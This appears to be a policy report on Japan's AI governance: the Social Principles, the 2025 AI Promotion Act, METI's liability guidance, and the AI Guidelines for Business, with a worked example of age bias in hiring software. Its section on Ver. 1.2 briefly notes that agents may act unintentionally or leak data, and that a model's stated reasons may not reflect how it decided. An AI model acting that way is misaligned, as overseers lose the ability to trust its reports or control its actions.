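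The group argued more convincingly that rules should depend on how a technology is used. Face recognition that unlocks a phone protects the owner, who knows about it and can switch it off, whereas people walking past a street camera can't switch off its face recognition. A rule for the technology as a whole would treat both uses alike. The group therefore wanted any binding rule to apply to a carefully chosen use, and it expected the authorities for cars and health care to build on their existing safety rules. But the Commission's draft also classified systems largely by use, so this argument is not an objection to the draft as a whole.

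### The weaknesses the group admitted

The group acknowledged that companies might have too little incentive to use a voluntary guideline. One idea was to award extra points in government procurement to companies that respected AI principles. The group had no firm plan for monitoring, but it suggested loosely tracking how many companies used the guideline, perhaps through a survey, and finding out why if few did.

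The government's own use of AI was another gap. Britain had published guidance for public bodies, and Canada required its own to assess the impact of automated decisions and give people a chance to object. The group found it hard to say that Japan had made progress here.

The most serious problem was liability. Japanese tort law generally requires a victim to prove negligence, and with AI it may be unclear who was negligent. The Product Liability Act makes the victim's task easier but covers only some cases, and neither law helps if the provider can't afford to pay. The group left these problems for later discussion.

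### The AI Promotion Act and its guideline

Japan's parliament passed a general AI law in 2025, but it was not the kind the group had argued against. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), as published by the government's Japanese Law Translation service, sets no technical requirements for AI systems. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, but the Act contains no penalties. It does not mention the Social Principles.

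Article 16 deals with part of the monitoring problem. The state is to analyse cases where AI has infringed people's rights and to give guidance and advice to those responsible. Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publish the names of businesses that violate their obligations. The article does not expressly give the government this power, only a general one to take "other necessary measures". Publicity could still hurt a well-known company. However, the article covers harm and does not require anyone to check how many companies follow the guidelines.

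The AI Strategic Headquarters, the cabinet-level body that the Act created, adopted the main guideline under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. The *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) cites the Social Principles as the basis for ten elements that everyone should consider, from national government to individual citizens. It sets no single standard of appropriate conduct, and each organisation is to respond in proportion to its size, role and risks.

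The guideline's ten principles include fair competition and innovation, so the government no longer interprets these two as the expert group did. The guideline also defines accountability as taking responsibility for one's actions and decisions, rather than in the narrow Japanese sense of a duty to explain. Otherwise it is close to the group's plan. It is voluntary and risk-based, and under it organisations should improve their AI governance through repeated cycles of planning, acting and checking.

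The guideline partly fills the gap on government's own use of AI. Each ministry must appoint an officer for AI governance, and the state should keep the basis of its decisions as clear as possible. These measures fall short of the chance to object that Canada provides.

### A review of the law and the principles

The Act requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI. The Cabinet approved the first on 23 December 2025, and a second followed about six months later. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) still names the 2019 principles, under a slightly different English title, as the aim of promoting innovation while reducing risk.

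The second plan calls for "responsible agile governance", mainly because of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. The risks it lists are large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, confusion over who is responsible, and cyberattacks carried out by AI on its own. In response, ministries are to continuously review their rules, including the AI Promotion Act. The plan combines legal measures with technical controls built into AI models and better management inside organisations. It also promises wider advice services for people harmed by AI.

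This means the group's 2021 judgement could still be revised. The group had said only that binding requirements were unnecessary "at the moment", and it expected the debate to continue. The plan doesn't commit the government to penalties or European-style requirements. But the continuing review of the Act makes either easier to propose, and the plan describes far more serious risks than those the group considered.

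Under the plan, ministries are also to consider what form the Social Principles should take in a society built around AI, and which judgements people should remain responsible for. The expert group had treated the principles as settled goals and only the means as adjustable, but the government is now prepared to adjust the principles as well.

### Who pays when AI causes harm?

METI returned to liability in August 2025 with a new study group, chaired by Tadashi Otsuka, a law professor at Waseda University. According to the group's opening slides, METI's *第1回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025), it was unclear how the AI Guidelines for Business, the ministries' current voluntary guidelines, affected a company's liability. METI feared that companies would neglect the guidelines as a result. Uncertainty about tort and product liability was also discouraging companies from developing and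 using AI, and disputes that needed technical expertise could keep victims waiting.

The outcome was METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), issued in April. It interprets existing law and creates no new liability. According to *METI Publishes "Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability"* (Shirane and Yasuda, 2026), the guidance distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that people rely on or that replaces them. Its example of an assisting tool is an image generator, with cases such as a clothing company that unknowingly uses a picture closely resembling someone else's. Its example of AI that people rely on is a system that inspects products for defects, where both the inspection contractor and the developer might be liable.

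The guidance may give companies an incentive to follow the voluntary guidelines, which the expert group could not find. EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments march 2026* (2026) concludes from the study group's first four meetings that a company's governance arrangements will be important in judging its liability. A company that ignored the guidelines could then be in a weaker position in court. Judges would decide how much weaker, and METI's interpretation does not bind them.

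The guidance is linked to the Social Principles indirectly. METI (2026) introduces the guidance as following the AI Guidelines for Business, earlier guidelines on contracts and the 2025 Act. The AI Guidelines for Business, in the English version from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, include the Social Principles as part of their background. Because the guidance works within existing law, it does not address one of the problems the expert group identified, that a victim may win the case and still receive nothing if the provider has no money.

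## What do companies do with the principles under the guidelines that followed?

Under METI's Governance Guidelines, a company turns the Social Principles into goals, compares its AI systems with those goals, and judges whether the harm from any gap is acceptable. METI published the first version on 9 July 2021, the same day as the expert group's second report, and Ver. 1.1 in January 2022. In April 2024 METI and MIC merged these guidelines with two of MIC's into the AI Guidelines for Business, which companies are now meant to use instead. All of these guidelines are voluntary. Surveys give some idea of how many companies know about the guidelines, but they don't show whether the guidelines have made AI systems fairer or safer.

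### The cycle of action targets

The Governance Guidelines set 14 main action targets and seven subordinate ones for companies that develop AI systems, operate them or supply data for them. METI wants every such company whose systems could do a certain amount of harm to carry out the targets. Most targets come with several examples, written as first-person accounts by imaginary companies. Real companies are free to adapt or ignore these examples.

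| Stage | Main targets | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 1-1 to 1-3 | Studies the benefits and harms of its AI, what the public will accept, and its own experience and skill with AI |
| Goals | 2-1 | Considers setting AI governance goals |
| Management system | 3-1 to 3-4 | Compares its systems with the goals, trains staff, shares information with business partners and prepares for incidents |
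| Operation | 4-1 to 4-3 | Keeps records, monitors each system and considers publishing information on its AI governance |
| Evaluation | 5-1 and 5-2 | Has independent people check the management system and considers asking outsiders for their views |
| New risk analysis | 6-1 | Repeats 1-1 to 1-3 |

All seven subordinate targets belong to the management system stage. They cover details such as what data suppliers should tell developers and how to rehearse for an incident.

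The cycle contains two loops. If the evaluation shows that the company is missing its goals, it redesigns the management system. If technology, regulation or public opinion has changed, the company goes back to the risk analysis and may change the goals themselves.

A company may opt out of four of the targets. It may skip assessing its own skills (1-3) or setting goals (2-1) if it judges the possible harm to be minor. It may also decide not to publish information (4-3) or consult outsiders (5-2), even if the possible harm is not minor. In each case the company should be "prepared to explain" its reasons, but it doesn't have to publish them, so the public may not learn of the decision unless somebody asks.

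One of METI's imaginary companies uses this freedom under 5-2 and sees no need to consult consumers or ethics experts, because its customers use its AI only in their own operations. That is reasonable for software that forecasts demand for spare parts, but much less reasonable for software that a customer uses to assess its own staff.

### Where the Social Principles come in

The Social Principles enter the cycle at Action Target 2-1, which gives a company three choices. It can write its own goals based on the principles, adopt the seven principles unchanged, or set no goals and be ready to explain why. Under the 2019 text, companies were to set their own principles, but METI asks them only to consider doing so. METI says it is desirable for companies without goals to understand the Social Principles and carry out the later targets.

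A newcomer can set goals most easily by adopting the principles unchanged. The hypothetical company that does this promises to respect all seven, including those the expert group had left mainly to the state.

Under Action Target 3-1, the company does a gap analysis, comparing each system with the company's goals. METI's Appendix 2 lists 43 items to check, from the planning of a system to its daily operation. One is whether the design lets people step in when necessary, for instance by taking back control or stopping the system.

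Education is one of two principles that reappear in much narrower form. In 2019 it meant schools and retraining for the whole population, but in the guidelines it means AI literacy for the staff responsible for AI (3-2). The small company METI describes relies on outside courses and a certification test, which one candidate passed after 25 to 30 hours of preparation. The large company requires every employee to take an online ethics course that takes about an hour.

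Under action target 3-3, developers, operators and data suppliers should tell each other about problems they cannot solve alone, taking care with trade secrets and acting "in accordance with the Principle of Fair Competition". METI does not explain what the principle rules out here, but presumably companies should not use talks about a faulty system to collude or to extract data from a weaker partner. The 2019 principles also warn about dominant companies collecting data unfairly, but no action target deals specifically with that.

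### A worked example

Suppose a small company develops software that shortlists job applicants for a supermarket chain. The company and its figures are invented, but the steps and checks come from METI.

The company first looks for past incidents with similar software and finds complaints of discrimination. Because it can't treat the possible harm as minor, it also assesses its own skills. It then adopts the seven Social Principles as its goals. One of them rules out unjustified discrimination, including by age.

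The chief technology officer turns the principles into questions for the developers. To check fairness, the developers follow an item in Appendix 2 and vary one attribute at a time to see how the results change. They take 1,000 test applications and change only the applicant's age. The software shortlists 300 of them when the age is 35, but only 180 when it is 55. Using another item in the appendix, the developers find a likely cause in the training data, which contain few older applicants.

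The company now has to weigh the severity, scope and frequency of the harm. Each affected person loses the chance of an interview, which is serious for someone looking for work. The chain receives 5,000 applications a year from people in their fifties, so with a difference of 12 percentage points, about 600 of them could miss out on an interview. The harm would also recur in every round of hiring. The technology officer discusses this with the developers and colleagues from outside the project, as METI recommends, and they decide that the harm is unacceptable.

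The developers add records of older applicants and remove past hiring decisions that seem to reflect prejudice, even though the software will then imitate the chain's real hiring less closely. In a new test, the software shortlists 290 applicants at age 55, which reduces the expected loss to about 50 interviews a year. The company accepts this, warns the chain about the remaining difference, and files the completed checklist with its progress report. The chain logs the software's inputs and outputs so that both companies can notice if the results drift. Later, employees who do not run the management system audit it, and the cycle begins again.

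The company might have gone ahead at once if the software had only sorted applications for a manager who read all of them. The same gap would then probably have kept far fewer people from getting an interview, and a warning to the chain might have been enough.

The example also shows two weaknesses. METI sets no limit for an acceptable difference, so the company decides whether 50 lost interviews are too many, and it does not have to consult applicants. The test can also miss indirect discrimination. Software that is not given an applicant's age can infer it from the year they left school, and changing the age alone would not reveal this. Employment law applies whatever the company decides, and METI warns that following the guidelines does not guarantee compliance with it.

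### Should a gap stop a project?

METI adds to Action Target 3-1 that it would be inappropriate for a company to stop developing or providing AI "simply because a gap was found". A gap is a starting point for improvement, and the company should look at the harm before deciding what to do.

There is a good case for letting a company continue a project after it finds a gap. Systems that learn from data always make some mistakes, and no data set represents everyone equally well, so a company that stopped at every gap would never finish anything. Developers would also have a reason not to look for gaps, or not to report them. METI's examples show the value of looking for gaps early. In one, an imaginary supplier noticed a risk near the end of a project and had to bear part of the cost of the redesign. It now shares its gap analysis with customers at the start, and its negotiations go more smoothly.

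The objection is that METI never tells companies when they must stop, only when they should not. If the harm is unacceptable, METI says the company should reexamine how it develops and operates the system. METI mentions the option of dropping a kind of AI altogether in the first stage, when a company sets its general policy, but not in 3-1. In addition, the people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the system.

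The instruction fits some principles better than others. A company can sensibly trade a little accuracy for a clearer explanation. But under the human-centric principle, AI must not infringe fundamental rights, which rules out even rare infringements. METI's instruction is defensible as written because the word "simply" leaves room to stop a project over the harm it would do. A second sentence on the kinds of harm that should end a project would have improved it.

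### From seven principles to ten

In 2024, METI and MIC published the AI Guidelines for Business, which combined the Governance Guidelines with MIC's 2017 draft for developers and its 2019 guidelines on using AI. The main text covers the society to aim for and what companies should do, and a separate annex covers how to do it. Most of what remains of METI's earlier work is in the annex, including the action targets and hypothetical examples, though the cycle also appears in the main text.

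The three values of 2019 (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) became the guidelines' "basic philosophy" in nearly the same words. The ministries believe that advances in technology do not change these values.

MIC and METI turned the seven principles into ten "common guiding principles". They kept the subjects of six, split the one covering fairness, accountability and transparency into three, and added safety, which had no principle of its own in 2019. According to the ministries' official overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), they drew the ten from what the Social Principles had in common with their own guidelines and with texts from the OECD, the EU, UNESCO, the G7 and the United States.

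Companies are to act on the first seven of the ten principles themselves: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries expect them to work with society, including government, on the other three: education, fair competition and innovation. This division is close to the expert group's reading of the 2019 text, with education added. Companies still have to make sure their own staff understand AI. On fair competition, the ministries wrote only one sentence, about maintaining a fair environment, and gave no steps to take.

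The new guidelines are stricter than METI's were on a few points. Companies should not develop, provide or use AI that is meant to manipulate people's decisions or emotions unfairly. The ministries also point out that software can infer sensitive attributes from related information, which the age test in the example would miss.

The later guidelines also cover companies that only use AI in their business, which METI's guidelines had left out, but they no longer cover data suppliers. A business that uses AI output to help assess a person should tell that person so and explain the result if asked. In the example, the supermarket chain should tell applicants about the software and explain to those who ask why they failed. This partly meets the OECD principle that people should be able to challenge a decision, but a rejected applicant has no right to demand an explanation.

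MIC and METI present the guidelines as a commentary for companies writing their own R&D and utilization principles. A company's AI policy can now consist of its responses to the ten guiding principles, or be a broader policy, such as one on data, that includes them. Companies therefore now work from these ten principles instead of the seven Social Principles, which have become background.

### What changed in March 2026?

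The ministries issued Ver. 1.2 on 31 March 2026, mainly to cover AI agents and physical AI. They define an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to reach a particular goal, and the definition includes systems with only limited autonomy. Physical AI does the same through machines that move or handle things in the real world. Ver. 1.2 mentions groups of agents that work together only in a footnote, and the ministries plan to add more about them in later versions.

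The ministries' summary of the changes lists new risks from agents, which may take actions nobody intended, send internal data to outsiders while working with other systems, and give attackers more ways in. Companies that provide agents should give them only the permissions they need and build in points where a person decides. Companies that use them should check the record of what the agents did and have a person make any decision that could have serious consequences. Developers are also warned that if they audit an agent by asking for its reasons, the language model's explanation may be plausible without describing how it reached the decision.

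The ministries also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, which affects gap analysis. They did this because people cannot tell from technical features alone whether a result is discriminatory. In the example, a test can measure the difference between applicants aged 35 and 55, but people have to judge whether the difference is justified.

The guidelines previously told developers of the most advanced systems to comply with the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan launched in 2023. Ver. 1.2 instead describes consulting the code as desirable. By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had published reports on how they follow it.

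The guidelines have also become long, which is a problem for small companies and local governments. METI therefore prepared a short guide for beginners, and MIC prepared a chatbot that helps readers find the passages they need.

### Do companies use the guidelines?

In fiscal 2025 the ministries asked businesses whether they knew of the AI Guidelines for Business and how far they used them. The results came up at a meeting on 12 March 2026, but the minutes, MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), contain no percentages. The ministries had sent the questionnaire to industry associations in information technology. An official agreed that this had made awareness look high, and hoped to include other industries the following year. The ministries also surveyed local governments, which knew the guidelines less well than businesses did.

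One member, Jitsuzumi, asked the ministries not to present the figures as a sign that the work was done. He argued that most respondents were companies that should all be using the guidelines, so the results showed that adoption was only partial. Even a high figure from a broad sample would show only that companies say they use the guidelines. To learn whether the guidelines reduce discrimination or accidents, researchers would have to compare the AI systems of companies that follow them with those of similar companies that don't.

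Published company policies are also hard to interpret, because one that resembles the Social Principles may have come from the principles themselves or from the same discussions. Fujitsu's AI commitment is dated 13 March 2019, about two weeks before ministers adopted the Social Principles, and NEC's principles on AI and human rights followed in April. Both companies knew the draft, since Fujitsu had commented on it and NEC had a seat on the council. METI interviewed both companies, the online marketplace Mercari and others for the Governance Guidelines, but the examples in the guidelines are hypothetical and don't show what any of these companies does.

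Investors' questions and the risk of liability give companies reasons to take part. European institutional investors had asked some of METI's interviewees about AI governance. At the March meeting, a member named Kozuka said developers of self-driving cars fear prosecution as well as civil claims, and argued that a developer who had followed socially accepted steps should not count as negligent. He wanted the ministries to promote the guidelines as a record of those steps.

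A company cannot carry out a gap analysis on an AI system it doesn't know about, and a separate survey suggests that many companies have this problem. The AI Governance Association, an industry body, asked 115 member companies about AI they might be using without realising it, and received 47 valid replies. About nine in ten respondents did not know whether their outside partners and suppliers were using AI, according to Sakuma, another member at the meeting. These companies belong to an association devoted to AI governance, so others probably know even less.
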